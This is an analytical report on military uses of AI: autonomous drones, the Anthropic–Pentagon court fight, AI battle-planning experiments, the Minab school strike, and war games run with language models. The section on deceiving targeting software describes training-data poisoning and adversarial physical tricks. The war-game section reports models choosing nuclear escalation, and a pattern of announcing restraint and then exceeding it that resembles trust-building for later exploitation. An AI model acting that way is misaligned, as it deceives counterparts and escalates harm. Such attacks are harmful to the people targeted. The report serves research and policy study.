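Requiring a person to pick the target is the biggest handicap when the radio link fails before the target comes into view, because a drone with terminal guidance has nothing to lock onto. Nobody seems to have published how often this happens, or how well drones perform if allowed to select their own targets.

The most direct evidence is a single reported test. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Ukrainian forces sent out ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 with authority to find and kill without human oversight. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, made the test public in June 2026, but the government has not confirmed it. According to his account, which Glavnoe reports in more detail, the drones flew three to five kilometres to a section of the front and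 searched it with no video link. Piloted drones checked the area afterwards and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers and one truck". Kokhanovskyy was not at the test, and said the developers never used the method more widely.

Two or three hits from ten drones would be a success rate of 20 to 30%, no better than ordinary manual flying. But nobody has said how many targets were in the area or how piloted drones would have done there that day, and the software is now more than two years old. An academic quoted by Tom's Hardware therefore went too far in concluding that the test must have shown the military advantage of keeping humans in the loop.

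Other reports suggest that the technology has advanced, but they don't give success rates. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian expert who described a Russian drone, launched in test groups of two to six, that reportedly selects targets and strikes without needing approval. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that in September 2026 a Swedish drone chose its own target and hit it, within limits that people had set on a map.

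Ukraine's own rule is not entirely clear. Small Wars Journal describes a ban on AI in the final stage of an interception, which taken literally would forbid the guidance modules that Ukraine buys in large numbers. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, which fits Ukrainian practice better. It also reports talks between the government and manufacturers about relaxing the ban. Even if the ban is relaxed, better data may be slow to come, because a drone with no link may leave no video or operator's log, making it hard to count its hits or check whether they were lawful.

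### Deceiving the software

An enemy can also exploit a drone's ability to choose targets, and Americans for Responsible Innovation describes three ways to do it. An enemy can corrupt the images used to train the software, so that it learns to mistake civilian vehicles for military ones. It can alter objects on the battlefield, as researchers did when they used pieces of tape to make software misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign. And if the software behaves predictably, an enemy can study it and arrange a situation that makes it fail. The group considers lost communications the strongest reason for autonomy, but also the most dangerous situation in which to use it, because nobody can call off a mistaken attack.

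These warnings come mostly from laboratory work, and the group does not show that anyone has done this to a drone in Ukraine. Both armies commonly use simpler tricks there, such as inflatable tanks and fake artillery, which fool people as well as software. CSIS found that recognition software can expose some decoys that the human eye misses, if engineers keep retraining it on new footage. Ukrainian companies also encrypt the software so that Russia cannot easily study it in captured drones.

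Terminal guidance gives an enemy less to exploit than software that chooses the target. A decoy has to fool the operator before lock-on, and after that the enemy can only try to make the drone lose or miss its target. If the software chooses, a disguise that fools one drone may fool every drone running the same version. Operators don't all make the same mistake, and they can warn each other about a new decoy the day they first see it.

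## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a supplier's ban on fully autonomous weapons

Governments and armies set the limits on Patriot batteries and Ukrainian drones, but in 2026 a supplier tried to set one for the American military. Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, use its language model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare". The Department ordered Claude removed from its systems and labelled the company a national security risk. Two courts have since reached opposite results. The dispute is a rare case in which a limit on autonomy had a contract value attached, although most of the money at stake came from the Department's punishment of the company.

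### From contract to blacklist

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for classified work, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

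Both bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Department asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, a new Department platform, and the Department asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Department would either label it a supply chain risk or obtain Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel firms to supply essential goods. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

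The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two statutes. On the morning of 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum justified the designation, was still emailing Amodei draft contract language and wrote that they were "very close". Within days of the designation, the Department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

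### Anthropic's case: the model is not reliable enough

Anthropic objected to mass surveillance mainly on grounds of rights. Its argument about weapons was mostly about engineering:

1. Language models sometimes act in ways their developers did not intend, and this is more dangerous when nobody is supervising them.
2. In lethal autonomous warfare, a single mistake of this kind can kill people.
3. Anthropic's training and testing indicated that Claude could not yet do such work reliably.
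4. Claude should therefore not do it for now.

Amodei told the Department that Anthropic set the limits because it knew how the models fail, not to second-guess the Department's operations. He also offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Two judges who later ruled against Anthropic emphasized it at the appeal hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They treated this as a reason to distrust the supplier, but it is at least as good a reason to keep the model out of fully autonomous weapons.

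The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and the public evidence for it is thin. Nobody seems to have published an error rate for Claude in choosing targets, or a comparison with human crews, who have also made terrible mistakes. A ban based on reliability should also end once the model is reliable enough, but the two sides never agreed on a test for that.

The wording leaves some doubt about how much the ban covered, because "lethal autonomous warfare" is not a category in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. A ban on software that hunts people would limit the military quite differently from one that also covered automatic missile defence.

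### The Department's case: a supplier must not hold a veto

The Department started from the principle that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operations. Anthropic agreed that the government should make military decisions, but did not accept that refusing to sell its technology for a particular use amounts to making a military decision.

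The next premise was that commanders must be able to count on a tool in the middle of an operation. This is true, and it matters more as a force depends more on the tool.

The Department then had to show that Anthropic might make Claude fail. Michael warned in his memorandum that the company could disable the model or change its behaviour during a battle. Anthropic gave detailed evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a copy the Department has installed, and the government offered nothing to contradict it. The Department uses a new version only after testing and approving it.

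The remaining, narrower fear was that Anthropic might train unwelcome refusals into the next version and that tests would miss them. Government lawyers argued that AI models are too large and opaque to inspect like hardware, as Huamani reported in *Judge* (2026). They may well be right, but the same problem exists with every supplier, including those that sign an "any lawful use" clause.

The Department singled out Anthropic largely because of the company's behaviour. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In January an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, though Amodei later told the Department that the company had no objection.

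Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders stated at a meeting on 4 December that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its bans. This is probably the Department's best evidence, because a ship's crew may have only a few seconds to respond to a fast missile, too little time to get a company's permission. But the call would have been necessary only for uses that the contract already prohibited, and a commander who had planned to do those jobs without Claude would not have needed to call.

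Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the Department's case by arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical tool, even if it never intends sabotage. That uncertainty is a sound reason for the Department to buy from someone else. The courts had to decide whether the Department could also label the company a security risk.

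### Why two courts disagreed

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. The case, before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, covered Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors, and the designation under section 3252, a procurement law. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that the law was aimed at covert acts and did not fit a company that openly insisted on a contract term. The Department had also failed to explain why milder measures would not be enough, and had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand.

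Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. The usage limits had been in place for two years while the Department praised Claude and cleared it for sensitive work. Talk of a supply chain risk began only after the dispute reached the press. Lin thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act and the friendly email of 4 March were hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

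On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the Department in case No. 26-1049. The case concerned the second designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the law requires no bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Department cannot use an old version for ever. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude.

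The difference between the two statutes explains much of the split, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the judges also disagreed about free speech, which the statutory difference does not explain. The majority found that the Department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. Lin required the government to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, and found that the government had not shown this.

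The evidence allows both readings, because Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the term and criticised the Department. The majority's reading is easier to accept for the exclusion from military systems than for the boycott Hegseth announced. The government conceded before Lin that no statute authorised the boycott.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" in the 2018 law means deliberate and deceptive interference, because the word appears alongside verbs such as "sabotage", and that openly enforcing a restriction would not qualify. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

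For now, Lin's ruling blocks the first designation, the boycott and the government-wide ban, while the second designation stands. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal against the ruling. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on the second designation, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because the circuit has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November,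 and as of early December the court does not appear to have decided whether to rehear it.

### The cost of the limit and the cost of the punishment

Suppose Anthropic had refused and the Department had simply ended the contract and hired another supplier, as Lin stressed it was free to do. The losses in that case would result from the limit, and any further losses result from the punishment.

| Who bore it | Refusal and an ordinary parting | Added by the punishment |
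|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | What remained of an agreement worth up to $200 million, and later Department contracts | By its own forecast, billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 |
| The Department | Replacing Claude in its own systems, and any value in the banned uses | A 180-day deadline, and removal from contractors' work as well |
| Other federal agencies | Nothing | Loss of Claude at agencies such as the Treasury and the State Department |
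| Contractors and customers | Some changes to products built on Claude for the Department | Cancelled contracts, rebuilt products and legal uncertainty |

If "billions" means at least two, the punishment threatened to cost Anthropic at least ten times as much as losing the whole agreement. But the forecast assumed that every measure would take full effect, and on 26 March, four weeks after the measures began, Lin suspended those before the San Francisco court. Government lawyers pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring, though Lin gave these little weight because most of the measures were by then on hold. The documented losses are smaller than the forecast. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Defense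 News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has already cost it billions, but Anthropic is a party to the lawsuit.

The Department does not seem to have published the cost of replacing Claude. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, Michael said in June that the work was about two-thirds done, and that OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini were going onto classified networks with minimal disruption. The deadline for removing Claude was 29 September. Michael had written the memorandum behind the change, so he had reason to make it sound easy. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and in April the press reported that the National Security Agency was starting to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Claude's replacements may therefore have been good enough for most work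 but weaker than Claude at some tasks.

The ban itself is not known to have prevented any missions. Neither side seems to have named a weapon in which the Department wanted to use Claude, and the Department had worked under the ban for two years without calling it a security problem. The Department did lose the option of using Claude in fully autonomous weapons in the future. That option could become valuable if language models turn out to be good at controlling weapons, but nobody has estimated its value.

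### What rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Huamani notes that OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the punishment. OpenAI and the Department reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked message to employees. This suggests that the deal included some kind of safeguard, but a competitor's description is a poor guide to what the contract allows in weapons. Hegseth's January memorandum required the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so companies that have signed since then have presumably accepted it.

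One supplier's ban prevents much less harm when the buyer can turn to rivals. Anthropic could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, but the Department could still use another company's model. In that case, the ban would prevent harm only to the extent that the other model made fewer mistakes than Claude.

The punishment may also discourage other suppliers from setting limits. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, the trade association CCIA (2026) argues that the appeals ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. CCIA is not neutral, since it had supported Anthropic in court, but a company that doubts whether its model is safe for a weapon does now have a reason to keep that doubt out of its contract. The Department may then learn of the problem later than it would like.

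### Supplier, armed forces or Congress

A supplier probably knows better than anyone how its model fails in testing, but it knows much less about how the military uses it. The armed forces understand the mission and can run realistic trials, but the department that wants a weapon also writes the directive that governs it and can waive the senior review.

The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the risks, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The ruling settles little about the role of Congress, which can pass laws that bind both the Department and its suppliers. "Any lawful use" means whatever the law permits, so if Congress banned a use, the clause would no longer cover it. The ban would apply to every supplier at once, so no company would lose business by insisting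 on it. But Congress usually passes only one large defence bill a year, while AI developers release new models every few months.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would not have given Anthropic the ban it wanted. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them. Its only categorical ban concerns decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. Otherwise it relies on human control and on the Pentagon's testing office, which would check that the weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon controlled by a language model would remain lawful if it met these requirements.

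Such testing could supply the evidence about reliability that both sides lacked in February. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office's funds by two-thirds, and an office that small might struggle to test many weapons properly.

The text has some support in both parties. It mostly follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft. The committee finished its work on 10 June. On 22 October the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the bill. As of early December, Congress does not appear to have passed a final version, and the provisions on autonomous weapons could still change or disappear when the Senate and House agree on a common text.

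## Military planning staffs: machine-written plans and human approval

Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare still let the American military use Claude for planning, because in planning the software only proposes and an officer decides. A planning staff is the group of officers who work out how a commander could carry out a mission. Software can now write their options in seconds, so checking and approving them can easily take longer than writing them. The US Air Force has measured the speed of such software, and the 2026 war with Iran has provided some evidence about what people miss when they give approval.

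### From mission to order

Under American doctrine, a staff first studies what the commander must achieve, with which forces, by when and under what restrictions. It then drafts several courses of action, which are plans for which forces do what and when. If the goal is to destroy a bridge, one option might be to send bombers from the north behind a jamming aircraft, and another might be to fire missiles from a ship at night. The staff war-games each option against the enemy's likely responses, compares the results and briefs the commander. The commander picks one, combines two or asks for something better, and the staff turns the choice into orders.

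Staffs spend much of their planning time collecting facts from other offices and making the parts of the plan fit together. A bomber may be able to approach from several directions, each with its own needs for refuelling, reconnaissance and jamming, and a change to one part means reworking the others. Every hour that headquarters spends planning also leaves the units below it with an hour less to prepare.

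Faster drafting shortens only part of planning. In the Air Force's scheme, drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. If all 13 steps took equally long, instant drafting would save about 8% of the planning time.

Some projects aim to automate more of the work. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project with Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft that is meant to provide planning help, decision support and automated workflows. The Pentagon does not seem to have published test results for Thunderforge, but it has published some for DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of Air Force experiments.

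### The DASH experiments

The Air Force ran three DASH experiments in 2025. After the first, it reported that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

In DASH-2, crews had to choose the best available weapon for each identified target. Six companies and one Air Force team watched crews do this unaided and then had two weeks to build tools. A general on the project told reporters that staff using traditional methods wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software wrote ten in about eight seconds (*Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, Breaking Defense, 2025). The software was therefore about 400 times faster per option.

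Some of the machine-written plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software's accuracy as "on par" with people's. Both statements can be true if people also wrote unworkable plans. Henley adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

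In DASH-3, in September 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain developed complete courses of action for problems that included planning an airstrike and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people typically took about 19 minutes, and evaluators judged 48% of their options viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options were viable.

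Those percentages come from comparing the best tool with typical human output. Seven teams took part, and the Air Force has not said how the other tools scored. Even if all seven were equally good, the highest score would usually beat the average by luck. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with the average crew, or the best tool with the best crew.

The conditions also favoured the winning tool. Its developers had cleaned up every spreadsheet and put the written guidance into a form the software could use. The human participants had an hour to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar material and solve problems outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

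Still, a real staff on the first night of a war would also be tired and facing unfamiliar problems, so its result may not be far from the 48%. The tools are more than a year old, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

The experiments show what the software adds, but the Air Force did not measure how much human approval reduces that gain. The published speeds allow a rough estimate of the reduction.

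### How many plans a staff can read

Two DASH-2 vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If an officer needs two minutes to check each solution, one vendor's output would take 200 hours to check. Ten officers could check 300 solutions in the same hour, or 5% of that output. Checking would probably take longer if the fault is a sensor that doesn't suit the weather, because the officer has to look up the forecast to find it.

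No commander wants 300 options for one problem. The software could rank them, and the staff could read the best three for each of 20 problems. Reading those 60 options would take one officer two hours, or two officers one hour. But the software would discard 99% of the options before anyone saw them. If the ranking includes fuel and speed but not the risk to a nearby hospital, all three remaining options may endanger the hospital. The staff would have more control if it also set the ranking criteria and read a random sample of the rejected options.

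The times from the smaller DASH-2 comparison show what approval does to the speed gain:

| Arrangement | Time until the commander has options |
|---|---|
| Staff write three by hand | 16 min |
| Software writes ten, nobody checks them | 8 s |
| Software writes ten, one officer checks all ten for 2 minutes each | 20 min 8 s |
| Software writes ten, one officer checks three for 2 minutes each | 6 min 8 s |
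| Software writes ten, one officer looks at each for 12 seconds | 2 min 8 s |

If nobody checks its options, the software delivers them 120 times sooner than the staff. If an officer properly checks three of them, it is only 2.6 times faster, and if one officer checks all ten, it is slower than writing three by hand. Spending twelve seconds on each option preserves more of the speed, but at that pace the approval is a formality. These comparisons slightly understate the software's advantage, since somebody should check the handwritten plans as well. A larger staff could also check options in parallel, which would take less time but the same amount of labour.

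Requiring approval can make a staff miss a moving target, such as a missile launcher that will drive away in five minutes when approval takes six. It has little effect on attacks against fixed targets, such as a building the staff plans to attack next week, as long as the staff starts early enough.

### How well people check machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that having a person oversee a machine creates a false sense of security. Sometimes the person makes things worse. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the correct angle more reliably than they do.

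Kahn's essay doesn't include data, but experiments have studied the subject. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, with or without a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students using it missed the problem about four times in ten, while students without it almost never did. When the aid recommended a wrong action, most students followed the recommendation, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

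Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and those who knew the most were less likely to, which suggests training can help. But neither experiment tested professional planners, who know more about their subject and work under more pressure.

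Checking also finds fewer errors per hour as the software improves. Suppose a reviewer stops two-thirds of bad plans and wrongly rejects one good plan in ten. If 70% of the software's plans are valid, review raises that share to 86% among approved plans, and the reviewer stops one bad plan every ten minutes. If 97% are valid, review raises the share to 99% and stops one bad plan every 100 minutes. Losing some good plans hardly matters when there are hundreds of others. The bigger concern is that a reviewer who almost never finds a fault will probably stop looking hard.

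Michael Santoro, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, concludes from such weaknesses that last-minute human override is the least reliable safeguard in combat. He argues that a model can learn any consistent cues soldiers use to judge a suspicious van, and that if they rely on intuition instead, stress and fatigue make it unreliable. He answers the objection that combat is too novel for a model by saying that hurried people also handle novelty badly, and the 48% in DASH-3 gives that reply some support. He wants people to decide in advance how to balance missed threats against civilian deaths, then watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong.

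The argument assumes that the person has no more information than the system. An officer who can telephone a unit, look at a new photograph or search the internet may have information that the software lacks. The value of human approval therefore depends on whether the officer has the time and permission to check other sources.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program. Staff use it to find and rank targets and to plan strikes, including the fuel and munitions needed. Claude scans and summarises documents inside the system, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

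American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026, and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. It also cites a general who said AI had cut the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. That speed could well save a crew from a missile, and waiting for approval in such a case would be dangerous.

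Staffs did not have to review a target every 86 seconds to keep up with a thousand strikes in a day. Albergotti's military sources say that the United States had compiled its target list over decades, that lawyers scrutinized it, and that people checked it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. They say that AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators had very little time to review the intelligence behind each target and that mistakes would follow.

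### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, explosives destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base and stood in the same walled compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them. Researchers at the monitoring group Airwars identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported higher totals.

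There is strong evidence that American forces hit the school. Video shows a Tomahawk missile hitting the adjacent base that day, and Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. Amnesty International found that guided weapons hit the school directly, along with 12 other structures in the compound.

The government has not accepted responsibility. In May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). President Trump said in June that he did not think American forces had carried out the strike, but in July he said that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November and does not appear to have done so since. A UN mission has reported grounds to believe that the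 strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Accounts of the cause therefore rest mostly on unnamed officials, but they agree that the target data was out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency's record still labelled the building as military when it reached Central Command, according to a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). An analyst had noticed the change by 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main database.

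A more serious allegation is that senior commanders knew some of the data was old. According to Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, databases carried warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date, and commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". Cohen's sources say this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

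Officials have given different accounts of AI's role in the US strike on an Iranian primary school. In March they told reporters that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. September reports on the unreleased investigation, summarised in IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), included reliance on Maven among the causes, along with old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent data, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American coverage. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence.

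These accounts are compatible. People may have made the original error years earlier, and staff may then have assumed the data was sound because Maven flagged no problem. That would be the same mistake the students in Skitka and colleagues' study made when their aid did not flag a problem.

It is less clear whether Maven recommended the school as a target. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that it did, whereas Albergotti's sources think the compound was already on the old list. Software can recommend a site because it is on a list, so both accounts may be right. The records may not show whether Maven recommended it. Airwars reports that a military spokesperson, asked about American strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2024, said it was impossible to tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning.

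### Would more human review have helped?

Another officer reading the same record would probably have approved the strike too. If each reviewer misses a bad target 30% of the time, two reviewers who check independently will both miss it only 9% of the time. But if they all rely on a database entry that wrongly lists a school as a naval building, any additional reviewers are likely to miss the error whenever the first does.

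A reviewer with newer information could easily have caught the error. Satellite images showed the school's brightly painted walls, sports field and separate entrances, and Air Force Times notes that it had its own website. Israeli officials told the Washington Post (2026) that nobody had cross-checked the target with their forces, who might have had better data.

If an officer needs ten minutes to look at a recent image and search for the site online, checking 1,000 targets takes 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Checking all 13,000 over the 38 days would take about seven people a day. Even if each check took an hour, the work would require about 43 people a day, and the intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at each major command.

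The delay need not have done much harm either. The building was fixed in place, and staff could have checked it at any time in the years before the war. Removing a target with doubtful data from the first day's list might have lost the advantage of surprise at that site, but it would hardly have lost the campaign. O'Connor reports that by July Cooper was telling Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted, so a shortage of approved targets early in the war would have caused delay more than lasting loss.

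A former official told the Associated Press that Hegseth's cuts to the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence stopped it from updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Staff already knew the lists were out of date.

If commanders did bypass the warnings, extra reviewers would have helped only if they had the power to stop a strike. A simple software rule could do some of this by blocking a target from going forward until somebody attaches a recent image, which would limit the people as much as the machine. Software could also compare old and new images and refer changed sites to analysts, so that they look where they are most likely to find something. But Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

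Outdated data led to similar disasters before AI planning tools existed. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA, using old maps, mistook the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Faster planning makes this kind of error more dangerous even if the error rate per target stays the same. If one target in 1,000 is wrong, a campaign of 500 strikes will probably include no such errors, while a campaign of 13,000 will include 13 on average.

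## War games and nuclear command: limits on AI in national strategy

A planning staff works out how to carry out a mission, but a government decides whether to order it, knowing that its rival will respond. Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary governments to see what the models choose. No government is known to have handed such decisions to a model, and seven of the nine nuclear powers have said that people will keep control of nuclear weapons.

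### Planning against an opponent

For a state, long-horizon planning means choosing a move now for its effect on what an opponent will choose later. Suppose a government fears that a neighbour will seize a disputed island next spring. Sending ships today might convince the neighbour that an invasion would fail, or prompt it to invade before more ships arrive. The government has to predict the neighbour's response, work out its own best reply, and predict the response to that. If each side has ten options at every turn, three rounds give a million possible sequences, of which human advisers can talk through perhaps a few dozen.

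An AI that could search far more possible sequences of moves than human strategists can would be valuable. It might find that a harmless-looking concession would leave the state without good options two years later, or find a series of offers that would end the dispute without a fight. Chess programs already plan this way, but in chess the rules and the opponent's goal are known. A government often doesn't know what its rival wants, and the rival has good reason to mislead it, so a ten-move plan can go wrong at the second move.

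Most of this value doesn't require the AI to act by itself, because a cabinet has time to consider the AI's advice during a dispute that lasts for months.

### Language models as heads of state

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which five language models each ran eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. The most extreme model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, and all five models are now long out of date.

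In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers in crises over allies, resources or the survival of a regime. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Then, without seeing the other's choice, each announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was changed knew that it was an accident.

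The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level of escalation or went beyond it:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

On Payne's scale, threatening a strategic attack ranks above actually using tactical nuclear weapons, so some games in the second row may have involved only threats. Gemini chose full nuclear war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice. Payne's main text attributes both GPT-5.2 cases to the accident rule, although some footnotes describe them as the model's choice.

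No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. Nuclear threats and strikes were also poor deterrents, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of them.

Some of Claude's play looks like long-term planning. At low stakes, it did what it had announced 84% of the time. At higher stakes, it usually went further than it had announced, and its opponents did not adjust. A human who played this way would seem to be building trust to exploit later, though the pattern alone doesn't prove that Claude planned it from the start.

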